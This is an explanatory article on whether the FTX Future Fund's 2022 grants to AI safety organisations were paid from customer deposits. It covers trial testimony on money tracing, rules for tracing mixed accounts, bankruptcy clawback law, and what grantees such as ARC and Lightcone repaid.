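# Did the FTX Future Fund's grants to AI safety groups come from customer deposits?

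## What was the Future Fund, and what did it give to AI safety groups?

The FTX Future Fund was a grant programme of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 it gave tens of millions of dollars to people working on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence. FTX went bankrupt that November with billions of dollars in customer deposits missing, and critics have concluded that those customers paid for the research.

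### FTX, Alameda and the collapse

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019, when he already owned Alameda Research, a trading firm that speculated on the same markets with its own and borrowed money. The two companies were officially separate, and FTX told customers that their deposits remained theirs to withdraw.

Deposits nevertheless reached Alameda in two ways. First, FTX in its early years had no bank account for customers' dollars, so customers wired them to accounts that Alameda controlled, including one in the name of a company called North Dimension. FTX then showed each customer a matching balance on its website, while Alameda held the dollars. Second, Alameda had its own trading account on FTX, and a special software setting allowed that account to run billions of dollars below zero, so Alameda could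 take out assets it had never put in.

Cryptocurrency prices fell steeply in the first half of 2022, and lenders asked Alameda for their money back. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses (American Bankruptcy Institute 2023, summarizing a Reuters report). He denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

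FTX failed within ten days in November 2022. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, much of which was FTT, a token that FTX had created. The rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT, the price dropped, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX was about $8 billion short of what it owed them. It stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th, and John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. Ray's team later reported that grants had come from bank accounts that mixed customers' deposits with company money, and the critics base their claim on this.

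### The FTX Foundation and its stated sources of money

Bankman-Fried's giving grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how money or a career can do the most good. Some of them take well-paid jobs so they can donate what they earn, which they call earning to give. Bankman-Fried adopted that plan at the age of 20, according to the FTX Future Fund's launch announcement (2022). Members who prioritize humanity's long-term future tend to rank advanced AI among the largest threats to it. That is why a cryptocurrency business in the Bahamas paid for machine learning research in Berkeley and at Cornell.

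The FTX Foundation, FTX's charitable arm, dates from February 2021, according to the EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* entry. In *The FTX Foundation for charitable giving*, Bankman-Fried (2021) pledged 1% of the exchange's fee revenue and offered users a vote on where the money went. The foundation later described itself as a "philanthropic collective" funded mainly by Bankman-Fried and other senior figures at FTX, in a description preserved by the Civic Tech Field Guide (2022). FTX's users and employees also gave through a scheme called FTX Giving, and their contributions went to FTX Philanthropy Inc., a non-profit company.

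The Future Fund's launch announcement also lists Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major donors. According to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*, Ellison was then co-chief executive of Alameda, Wang was FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, and Singh was its head of engineering. All three later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried.

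The stated donors include customers, but only those who chose to give. The critics are concerned with the deposits of customers who made no such choice. The Foundation's own statements cannot show whether those deposits funded the grants, because a donor's name does not identify the bank account that the cash came from. The founders' fortunes consisted largely of shares in their own companies and tokens such as FTT, and someone has to turn these assets into dollars before a charity can spend them. ABI also reported that the Fund set its spending target without disclosing an endowment.

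Some applicants had trouble finding out who would be paying them. In the comments under the launch announcement, staff from three University of California campuses asked for details such as the Foundation's full name, address and charitable status. The commenter from Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm that the FTX Foundation was a tax-exempt charity under US law. "FTX Foundation" was a name for the whole charitable arm, and FTX Philanthropy Inc. was the non-profit company within it.

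### How the Future Fund worked

The Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022 as the FTX Foundation's programme for the long-term future. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. Its areas of interest included AI, the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, better institutions, economic growth and effective altruism. Nick Beckstead, previously at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was chief executive. The rest of the founding team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism.

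The Fund's four-person team could not easily vet hundreds of millions of dollars of grants, so it let others choose. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) describes how independent part-time grantmakers, called regrantors, received budgets to spend at their own discretion over about six months. A first group of 21 tested the scheme, and by June there were more than 100. According to the Fund's June 2022 update, each regrantor had between $100,000 and a few million dollars to allocate and submitted each recommendation to the staff. The staff screened it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. More than half of them had made no grants by June, while a few had used up their budgets and received new ones.

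The Fund also ran an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 awards. Its staff chose another 25 projects themselves, and these received more than half of the money.

The regranting model is still in use after the Fund's end. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, took much of its approach from the Fund, as Manifund's founder Austin Chen acknowledges in Chen and Carol (2026), *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*. Ellison, who has served her prison sentence, began working at Manifund in July 2026 under the pen name "Carol".

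### Totals, promises and payments

By June 2022 the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and it expected to add roughly $25 million soon. The breakdown below comes from the FTX Future Fund's update; the parts do not add up exactly because the Fund rounded them.

| Route | Awards | Total | Of which in the category "Artificial Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 awards, $11 million |
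| Open call | 69 | $26–27 million | 15 awards, $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 award, $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 awards, $20 million |

AI accounted for 29% of the awards and 15% of the money. The average AI award was about $260,000, less than half the average for everything else, and most of the AI awards came through regrantors. Much of the AI money therefore went to many people in small amounts. For example, one regrant of $37,500 supported one person's AI safety research, and more than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer work, mainly on AI safety.

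These totals count awards, not all of which were paid. Later accounts tend to blur the difference. ABI, for instance, reported that the Fund had "spent" the $132 million by June, but the Fund wrote only that it had "made" grants and investments worth that amount. The Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday, November 10, the day before the bankruptcy filing, in an open letter reported by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. They wrote that they were "devastated" about the committed grants now in doubt. According to ABI, some university researchers never received what the Fund had promised them, while others were trying to return money they had received. The larger gifts that Bankman-Fried had talked about were never made. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the crash had wiped out billions of dollars earmarked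 for good causes.

The $132 million includes investments in companies as well as grants. The update lists two investments, $10 million in the vaccine developer HelixNano and $1 million in Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Neither was an AI safety project. The $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic did not come through the Future Fund and is not included in any of these totals.

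The Future Fund was only part of FTX's charitable giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, the company's bankruptcy lawyers later gave a court-appointed examiner a list of over 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX Group.

### What AI safety received

The $20 million covers only awards up to June. The best available figure for a longer period comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), which uses the Fund's grant database to estimate about $32 million between February and August 2022. It excludes donations after 1 August because, it says, recipients had to return many of them. The January 2025 version repeats the estimate and the warning that it may be too high if the Fund never fulfilled some of the grants. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a figure of $30 million "earmarked" for AI safety. The two figures are close, but both may come from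 the Fund's own list of awards, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what was actually paid.

It is also debatable which grants count as AI safety. The Fund gave about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy to make its own grants on long-term issues. Some of that money may well have helped people into AI safety work. Including it would raise the total considerably, but no published breakdown shows how much supported AI safety.

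There is evidence that a few recipients were actually paid. FTX's new management said in a court motion that the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The transfers took place between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems follow their designers' intentions, confirmed in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million. The other amounts below are awards from the June update.

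| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | not stated in the motion as reported | paid, May–September 2022 |
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model | award |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2 million | the LessWrong forum, events and office space | award |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | theoretical research on AI alignment | award |
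| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | grant to the organisation | paid, 2022 |
| ML Safety Scholars Program | up to $490,000 | a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students | award |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | a new survey of AI researchers' forecasts | award |

Lightcone's total was probably higher than the table shows. Some accounts put it at about $4 million, and the estate's later complaint lists transfers from March to October 2022, well after the update. Lightcone is also less clearly an AI safety group than the others, since the Fund described Lightcone's office space as serving effective altruist organisations in general.

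### FTX beside the field's other funders

AI safety was a small field in 2022, so a new donor of this size mattered. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that it spent about $73 million on AI safety that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. FTX supplied 27% of the four funders' total if the Future Fund gave $32 million, or 19% if it gave only the $20 million it reported in June. Both percentages leave out the safety teams inside AI companies, which the same overview estimates cost about $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. Including those teams lowers FTX's share to between 15% and 21%.

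The Future Fund was the second-largest charitable funder of AI safety in the year it existed, well behind Open Philanthropy and well ahead of everyone else. It could matter more to particular organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a recommended grant of $5.16 million in November, the month of the collapse. The Center for AI Safety received more than that from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center had a broader range of funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it almost $2.2 million that year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million in November, the same amount as the FTX grant that the Alignment Research Center had decided not to spend.

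## Were the grants paid from accounts that held customers' money?

Ray's finding that the grants came from mixed accounts does not establish that a particular grant was paid with customers' money. Bank records show what entered and left a mixed account, but matching payments to deposits requires choosing a rule.

### The estate's second interim report

On 26 June 2023 the estate published its second interim report, *The Commingling and Misuse of Customer Deposits at FTX.com*. The first, in April, had covered failures of management and control (Huang and Pettigrove, 2023). For this report, Ray's team identified the main bank accounts into which customers had wired money, named them "Primary Deposit Accounts", and mapped the money going in and out. The team estimated that FTX.com, the international exchange, owed its customers $8.7 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. According to Unchained,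 over $6.4 billion of that was misappropriated cash and stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency).

In a statement quoted by The Block, Ray accused the former executives of misusing deposits "with abandon". His team's list of uses, which Gizmodo reproduced, includes speculative trading, luxury property and "political and other donations". A former Alameda employee told the team that the FTX Group did not meaningfully distinguish customers' funds from Alameda's, according to Axios' *FTX management details new allegations on misuse of customer funds* (2023). The team cautioned that its analysis, which did not cover the separate American exchange FTX.US, was "ongoing, incomplete and subject to change".

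A short passage on the FTX Foundation describes two payment routes. In one, FTX Group companies transferred money to the Foundation, which then made grants. The team gave four examples of accounts that supplied these transfers: North Dimension's account ending in 8738, two Alameda accounts ending in 4456 and 4464, and an FTX Trading account ending in 9018. All four held both customers' and company money. Other accounts may have contributed.

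Customers' money reached the four accounts in different ways. Peter Easton, an accounting professor at the University of Notre Dame, traced FTX's money for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's trial. *FTX Failure*, a set of slides reproducing his trial exhibits, lists 8738 and 4456 among the accounts that accepted customers' deposits and shows 4464 and 9018 outside that group. This is compatible with the estate's finding, because Easton also told the jury that customers' money moved from the deposit accounts into other Alameda and FTX accounts.

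At other times the Foundation authorized a grant and an FTX Group company wired the money straight to the recipient from a mixed account. Ray's team gave two examples, both paid from North Dimension's account 8738:

- On 19 May 2022, $300,000 went to an individual to write a book about how to work out what humans' utility function is. A utility function is a mathematical description of how much someone values different outcomes.
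- On 30 June 2022, $400,000 went to an organisation that posted animated YouTube videos about rationalist and effective altruist ideas.

The passage names neither recipient and attributes both grants to the Foundation, without mentioning the Future Fund. Both were probably Future Fund grants, since the Fund was operating by then and supported this kind of work. The book's subject borders on AI safety, where researchers ask how to describe human values precisely enough for a machine to act on them. But neither grant went to an established AI safety research group.

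The estate did not publish a ledger matching each grant to an account, so readers cannot use the report to look up which account paid the Center for AI Safety or the Alignment Research Center. Ray has acknowledged that FTX's assets are very hard to trace to a particular source. The estate also had an interest in the answer, because it was trying to recover money for creditors.

The report's examples don't show how much of the money in North Dimension's accounts belonged to customers, but a court filing gives a rough idea. Blockworks' *ICYMI* reported that North Dimension had taken in at least $2 billion by late December 2021, about $1 billion of it customer deposits. That was months before the two grants, and the proportions may have changed by then. The other half was not necessarily profit that FTX or Alameda had earned, since Easton told the jury that some of the money FTX raised from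 outside investors also went to North Dimension.

### Whose dollars left the account?

Critics often conflate the claim that a grant left an account holding customers' money with the claim that customers' money paid for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an account holds $80 million of customers' money and $20 million of the company's, and the company pays out $30 million. The whole payment leaves an account holding customers' money, but up to $20 million of it could be the company's own.

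Under a pro rata rule, each payment draws on both owners' money in proportion, so customers' money covers 80% of the $30 million, or $24 million. Another tracing rule treats the company's own money as spent first, so its $20 million is used up and customers' money covers the remaining $10 million. Courts often apply this second rule when someone has mixed another person's money with their own, because it leaves as much of the victim's money as possible in the account to be recovered. The rule that most helps customers in a recovery case therefore gives the lowest figure for how much of their money went to the grants.

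Under "first in, first out", or FIFO, the oldest deposits leave first, so the result depends on who deposited first. The table applies these rules to the $30 million and, separately, to a single $400,000 grant from the full account.

| Tracing rule | Customers' share of $30 million | Customers' share of one $400,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | $24 million | $320,000 |
| Company money spent first | $10 million | $0 |
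| FIFO, customers deposited first | $30 million | $400,000 |
| FIFO, company deposited first | $10 million | $0 |

"Last in, first out" (LIFO) reverses the two FIFO results. Under all of these rules, the customers' share of the $30 million is at least $10 million, because the company had only $20 million of its own. But a small grant, taken alone, could have come entirely from the company or entirely from customers, depending on the rule. Most of the Future Fund's AI grants were small enough for this to apply.

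What made a deposit "customers' money" is also a legal question. According to Axios, Ray's team noted that FTX's terms of service did not say what the company would do with ordinary currency or promise to keep it separate. The terms gave cryptocurrency more protection. In *Limited Objection*, FTX customers Kavuri, Abd-El-Razek and Rabitte (2024) argued in the bankruptcy court that under those terms customers kept title to their digital assets at all times. The two examples in the estate's report were bank transfers, so the gap in the terms on ordinary currency is more relevant to them. Here "customers' money" means money that customers deposited, whoever legally owned it afterwards.

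### What the criminal case showed about donations

Prosecutors said more about political donations than about charitable gifts. According to the summary in *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (Shroff and Reavis, 2024), the December 2022 charges alleged that customers' money went to startup investments, real estate, political donations and personal spending. The summary does not mention charitable gifts. The February 2023 indictment cited an internal Alameda spreadsheet that tracked over $100 million in political contributions, according to Fortune (2023).

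On 18 October 2023 Easton told the jury that he had analysed the use of customers' money for investments, political contributions, charitable foundations and real estate. The transcript, which Kavuri and colleagues attached to their court filing, shows how he reached his conclusions.

For each payment, Easton added up the deposits into the paying accounts, going back a day at a time until they were enough to cover it. He then divided those deposits into customers' money and other money. If the other money was less than the payment, customers' money must have covered the rest. The table gives seven of his examples, with the minimum amount of customers' money in each, which is the payment minus the other money.

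| Payment | Amount | Other recent deposits | Minimum from customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Digital Assets, a crypto mining company | $550.9 million | about $57 million | about $493 million |
| K5 Global, an investment firm | $300 million | $127 million | $173 million |
| SkyBridge Capital, an investment firm | $45 million | $18 million | $27 million |
| FTX Foundation | $20 million | none | $20 million |
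| Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group run by Bankman-Fried's brother | $20 million | none | $20 million |
| Political donation by the FTX executive Ryan Salame | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Political donation by Nishad Singh | $1 million | about $500 million | no minimum |

Singh's $1 million donation is the closest parallel to an ordinary AI safety grant. About $1.5 billion of customers' money had entered the account around the same time, along with roughly half a billion dollars from elsewhere. Easton said it was impossible to trace the donation directly to customers, but he thought their money had probably paid for it because much more of the money was theirs.

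The gift to the FTX Foundation is the most relevant to the Future Fund. On 5 October, North Dimension sent the Foundation $20 million in five wires. The only deposits into Alameda's accounts the day before were $25 million of customers' money. Easton concluded that the donation "must have come from customer funds". He did not give the year, but it was probably 2021, because he included the gift in a breakdown of spending up to June 2022. The Future Fund opened almost five months later. Some of the $20 million may have paid for its grants, but Easton did not trace the money beyond the Foundation.

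Easton's "must" also depends on matching each payment to the most recent deposits, which leaves out money that was already in the account. This resembles last-in, first-out accounting, and a first-in, first-out method could give a different answer. David Lisner, one of Bankman-Fried's lawyers, asked whether longer or shorter periods would have changed the conclusions. Easton answered "Absolutely not" and said he had checked, though he had not presented that analysis to the jury.

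Easton's evidence on charitable donations consisted of two gifts, $20 million to the Foundation and $20 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, both made before the Future Fund existed. News reports made this evidence sound broader. DL News reported that most of the money came from customers in almost every case Easton discussed, including charitable donations, and Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business listed charity foundations among the uses he had identified.

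Easton's breakdown of spending has the same limit. At the end of June 2022, FTX owed customers $11.3 billion in ordinary currency, but the accounts that should have held it contained $2.3 billion. Easton divides the missing $9.0 billion by use, attributing $19.0 million to the FTX Foundation and $20.5 million to Guarding Against Pandemics, together less than half of one percent. He told the jury that these were the two donations he had already discussed. His breakdown has no separate category for Future Fund grants wired directly to recipients. If his total includes any, they are probably under "Other", a $3.1 billion category that he said he had not really analysed.

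Paige Owens, a forensic accountant at the FBI, testified the same day about political donations by Bankman-Fried, Singh and Salame. At the government's request, she used LIFO to trace their money back to company accounts, including North Dimension's. Prosecutors said some of the money also went to Building a Stronger Future, another organisation run by Bankman-Fried's brother, according to Blockworks' *‘This is a joke,’ Judge Kaplan scolds lawyers*. Owens identified the account that paid for each donation, but not how much of the money in that account belonged to customers. Under cross-examination, she agreed that FIFO was also a common method and could produce different results, and that the dollars in an account can't be told apart.

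Neither witness mentioned the Future Fund or a grant to an AI safety group. Easton did discuss one AI organisation, Anthropic, in which Alameda had invested $500 million. According to White's *The FTX trial, day eleven*, at least $384 million of that had to be customers' money. Alameda received shares in return, so this was not a charitable gift.

The jury could convict Bankman-Fried without deciding where the money for any particular grant came from. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The forfeiture was a single sum for the whole fraud, which Kaplan could calculate without tracing individual grants.

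### Was there company money left to spend?

The defence's main answer to the tracing evidence was that dollars are interchangeable. White, who covered the trial in her newsletter, compares this to a child's lunch money. A child with $5 from a parent and $5 of her own can buy a $5 lunch and still pay for a $1 candy bar with her own money. If she has only the parent's $5, she has to use lunch money for the candy. The defence's argument therefore works only if the company had enough money of its own in the accounts.

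Easton's figures suggest that it did not. CoinDesk's *‘Oh, Yes’: Accounting Prof Says Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX Definitely Mishandled Customers' Money* (2023) reports that, by his analysis, the bank balances had fallen below what FTX owed its customers by about March 2021, almost a year before the Future Fund opened. The invented account above therefore overstates what FTX held, because it contains all of the customers' $80 million plus another $20 million. At the ratio Easton found for June 2022, it would contain only about $16 million. Even if the company had spent its own money first, none would have been left, and a grant paid then would have used customers' money.

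This is the best argument that customers paid for the grants, and it applies to the small ones too. But it depends on treating dozens of accounts as a single pool and on assuming that no new company money arrived before a grant went out. Lisner tested a similar assumption with an example in which Alameda's trading account on FTX is 15 bitcoin below zero, Alameda adds one bitcoin of its own, and it then pays out ten. Easton said he would count all ten as customers' money, because the account was still below zero. But one could reasonably say that Alameda supplied one of the ten. Similarly, a grant paid just after a deposit of trading profits or exchange fees could have come from company money, even while the company owed its customers billions.

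Easton could not say how often that might have happened. Bankman-Fried had publicly pledged a share of FTX's fees to charity, so fees are an obvious alternative source for the grants, but Easton told Lisner that he had not analysed FTX's revenue. Determining whether fees funded a particular AI safety grant would require knowing the paying account's deposits and balance at the time of the payment.

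## What did the estate recover from grantees, and on what legal ground?

Under US bankruptcy law, the estate could take back grants and other gifts that FTX made shortly before it failed, whether the money came from customers, investors or trading profits. Lawyers call this a clawback. By March 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from charities without suing them.

### How clawback law works

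On 30 June 2022, North Dimension wired $400,000 to an organisation making animated videos. To recover it, the estate would start from section 548 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, which covers payments a company made up to two years before its bankruptcy filing. For FTX, that period began on 11 November 2020, so it includes every Future Fund grant.

The estate would then have to prove either actual fraud or that an insolvent company made the payment for too little in return. Actual fraud means that the company intended "to hinder, delay, or defraud" people it owed. Only the payer's intent counts, so a recipient who suspected nothing may still have to repay. The second ground doesn't require bad intent. The estate can undo a payment if the company was already insolvent, or became insolvent by making it, and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A donor usually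 gets little or nothing back, so this covers most donations by an insolvent company.

Grantees would have struggled to show that FTX was solvent in 2022. White's *Not just one bad apple* reports that the estate, in a suit against Binance, argued that the FTX companies were certainly insolvent by early 2021 and may have been from the start. An early date suited the estate because it made more payments recoverable, but Easton's trial analysis points to a similar date.

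A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that it gave the company value in return. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers* describes someone who pays $300,000 for a house worth $1 million, from a seller who then goes bankrupt. The estate can undo the sale, but the buyer has a claim on the house for the $300,000. A charity is in a weaker position, because "value" here means property or the settlement of a debt, and a grantee typically gives its donor neither.

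Some early commentary was more optimistic. In November 2022 a Financial Times article, mainly about political donations, reported the view of James Cox, a law professor at Duke University, that the law protects people who accept money without knowing it came from wrongdoing. A reader quoted the article under an explainer by Open Philanthropy (2022), where commenters also discussed whether charitable work could count as value in a related type of clawback. One doubted it, because such work restores no money to the company. Another suggested, "cynically", that FTX had at least improved its reputation.

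A grantee's liability also depended on the route its grant took. Section 550 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, *Liability of transferee of avoided transfer*, allows the estate to recover money from the first recipient or from anyone who received it later. A later recipient is safe if it gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the original payment was open to challenge. A grantee paid directly by North Dimension was a first recipient and could not use this protection. If the money went through FTX Philanthropy Inc., which was not one of the bankrupt companies, the grantee was a later recipient and might have had a better defence. It is unclear how the rule applies to a charity that did the work it was funded to do. The charity's employees and suppliers were much safer because they had provided labour or goods in return for the money.

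One commenter under Open Philanthropy's explainer wrote that a grantee might have been fully protected if its grant came from a salary that FTX paid an employee, who then donated it through a charitable account. The estate might be unable to challenge the salary, and so could not pursue the grantee either. This may have applied to a few grantees, since the Future Fund's staff had said that they sometimes paid grants from board members' charitable accounts.

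The *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* also exempts some charitable gifts from recovery. An insolvent person who earns $200,000 a year can give up to 15% of that income ($30,000) to a qualifying charity, and their bankruptcy estate cannot recover the gift on grounds of insolvency alone. Larger gifts qualify if they match the person's usual giving. But the exemption covers only gifts by a "natural person" (a human being), so it does not apply to donations by FTX or Alameda. It also gives no protection against a claim of actual fraud, so extending it to companies would not have been enough to protect FTX's grantees.

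### Why a clawback does not show whose money it was

Under section 548, the estate has to show that the payment involved "an interest of the debtor in property", meaning that the bankrupt company had a stake in the money. It does not have to show that customers had deposited the money. A charity that repaid a grant may have accepted that the money came from FTX, or may have wanted to avoid legal costs and bad publicity. Neither explanation is evidence that the grant came from customers' deposits.

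A grantee could have tried the critics' claim as a defence. If the deposits still belonged to customers, as some customers argued about their cryptocurrency, then arguably they were not FTX's property and the estate had no right to recover them under section 548. This argument would have been hard to win, because courts usually treat money in a company's own bank account as the company's unless someone else can trace a share of it.

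The estate has sometimes alleged that customers' money was involved. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion* (2025), the recovery trust claimed that most of the money in that case came from FTX.com deposits. Such an allegation can support a claim of actual fraud, but an estate does not need it to recover a gift the company made while insolvent.

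### The recovery effort as a whole

Robert Cleary (2024), the court-appointed examiner who received the list of over 1,200 donations, gives the fullest account of the recovery effort. The estate's lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell, working with a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, had contacted more than 300 non-profits that together received over $200 million. They began with the largest donations and worked down. When organisations did not cooperate, the lawyers used a bankruptcy rule that allows an estate to demand documents and testimony.

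Part of the negotiation was establishing that the money had come from the FTX Group at all. By March 2024, more than 50 non-profits had paid back about $70 million without litigation, roughly 35% of what the contacted organisations had received. These figures cover all of FTX's charitable giving, and Cleary does not separate out AI safety. The estate does not appear to have published a later total for charities. White reports that nine political organisations returned a separate $14 million.

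One suit involved the head of the Future Fund. The estate sued Nick Beckstead, Bankman-Fried, the FTX Foundation and others over more than $71 million that, it alleged, had gone from mixed Alameda and FTX accounts to life sciences companies. By May 2024 it had settled with everyone except Bankman-Fried. That money had nothing to do with AI safety, but several other cases did:

| Grantee | FTX money at issue | Outcome |
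|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26,786,503 from 2022, about $2.7 million from 2018–19 | repaid all the 2022 money and kept the rest |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | returned by 2024, minus costs |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | all its FTX funds | returned in full |
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | subpoena request in October 2023, no reported outcome |
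| Lightcone Infrastructure | about $4 million in grants and a disputed $1 million deposit | sued in May 2024, later returned about half its funding |

### Effective Ventures and the research groups

Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, with separate charities in the United States and Britain. Its settlements, reached in late 2023, came to about $26.8 million and probably account for more than a third of the $70 million. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission report quoted in a discussion begun by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. The American charity therefore paid the other $22.54 million. Most of the American charity's grants had been for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, so its settlement mostly concerned general effective altruism funding and only partly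 AI safety.

In return for the 2022 money, the estate dropped its claims on about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. Those gifts were too old for section 548. State laws, which a bankrupt estate can also use, often reach back four years, but the 2018 gifts were mostly or entirely older than that. Alameda's insolvency would also have been harder to prove for 2018. One commenter in the discussion thought Effective Ventures had probably concluded it had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts, though it might also have feared the publicity of a court fight.

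Effective Ventures may not have repaid the estate out of the money it received from FTX. It announced that it had secured funding for the settlements and that its projects would not have to contribute anything further. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If so, Open Philanthropy covered the cost of work that FTX had funded.

In a 2024 update, ARC wrote that it had returned its $1.25 million grant to the estate, "less legal and administrative expenses". BERI, which supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

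Bloomberg Law reported that on 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena against the Center for AI Safety, seeking information about the payments and any related contracts. At that point the estate had not sued for the money. No public account shows whether the organisation repaid anything. White does not list it among the charities that the estate sued in November 2024. Its absence is consistent with a private settlement, but her list is incomplete.

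### The Lightcone lawsuit

Lightcone did not settle early, and the estate sued on 13 May 2024 under section 548, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The main defendant was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the non-profit through which Lightcone operated and received its grants. The estate also sued the company that owned Lightcone's conference venue, the FTX Foundation, and a separate corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. Habryka wrote that that corporation had never done anything except receive a $50 deposit from him.

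The complaint listed transfers on 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), the estate wanted $4.9 million back and accused CFAR of ignoring its letters for months in 2023. The estate said CFAR responded only after a motion that October demanding information.

The two sides disagreed most sharply about a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid when Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a former hotel in Berkeley that became the conference venue Lighthaven. The estate called the deposit an outstanding loan. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money, which was still with the escrow company, the neutral firm that held it during the sale. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX's bankruptcy. The escrow company then tried to contact North Dimension to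 return the money but got no answer. This suggests that the deposit, at least, came from North Dimension's mixed account.

Protos describes the deposit as additional to the $4.9 million, but Habryka said the complaint's total already included it, along with about $4 million in grants. He said Lightcone had spent almost all of the grant money before the collapse, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and that no FTX money had gone into buying the venue. Spending a grant on its intended purpose is not a defence to a clawback, which Habryka accepted when a commenter reminded him.

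Habryka admitted leaving some of the estate's letters unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised him to wait. He later thought this advice was something of a mistake. Lightcone eventually offered about $700,000 out of roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, and the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. Another commenter calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents for each dollar of the grants. Lightcone had also asked other funders for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund this.

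The case ended in a settlement. Lightcone Infrastructure later wrote in a fundraising post that it had returned around half of its FTX funding and spent an amount equal to another 15% on legal fees. On $4 million of grants, that would be about $2 million returned and $600,000 in legal fees. Jaan Tallinn and SFC, an organisation connected to his Survival and Flourishing Fund, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, more than twice what Lightcone had offered.

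Tallinn treated part of the money as an advance on future donations. He would pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld a total of $1.29 million. So FTX's creditors received money from another AI safety donor, and Lightcone expected less support in later years to make up for the cost of work it had already done.

### The deadline and the small grantees

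An estate generally has two years from its bankruptcy filing to bring clawback suits, which gave FTX's estate until about 11 November 2024. It filed 23 suits on Friday 8 November, according to Fortune (2024), and White counted more than thirty within a few days. A potential defendant can agree to extend the deadline, and the trust sued the mining company Genesis Digital Assets as late as September 2025.

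In the November 2024 suits, the estate sought to recover charitable donations, including about $570,000 from Nonlinear, an effective altruist group that had moved into AI safety, and $680,000 given to the Goodly Institute for AI tools to help people make decisions. It also sought $1.2 million from SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and $508,000 from Manifold Markets. The outcomes of these four suits do not appear to have been reported.

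Open Philanthropy's lawyer knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received demand letters, which cost almost nothing to send. But the estate's lawyers told Cleary that pursuing the smallest donations would probably cost more than it recovered. They gave a similar reason in the Effective Ventures case for not suing the many smaller groups to which the American charity had passed on FTX money. Those groups might also have been able to use the protection for later recipients.

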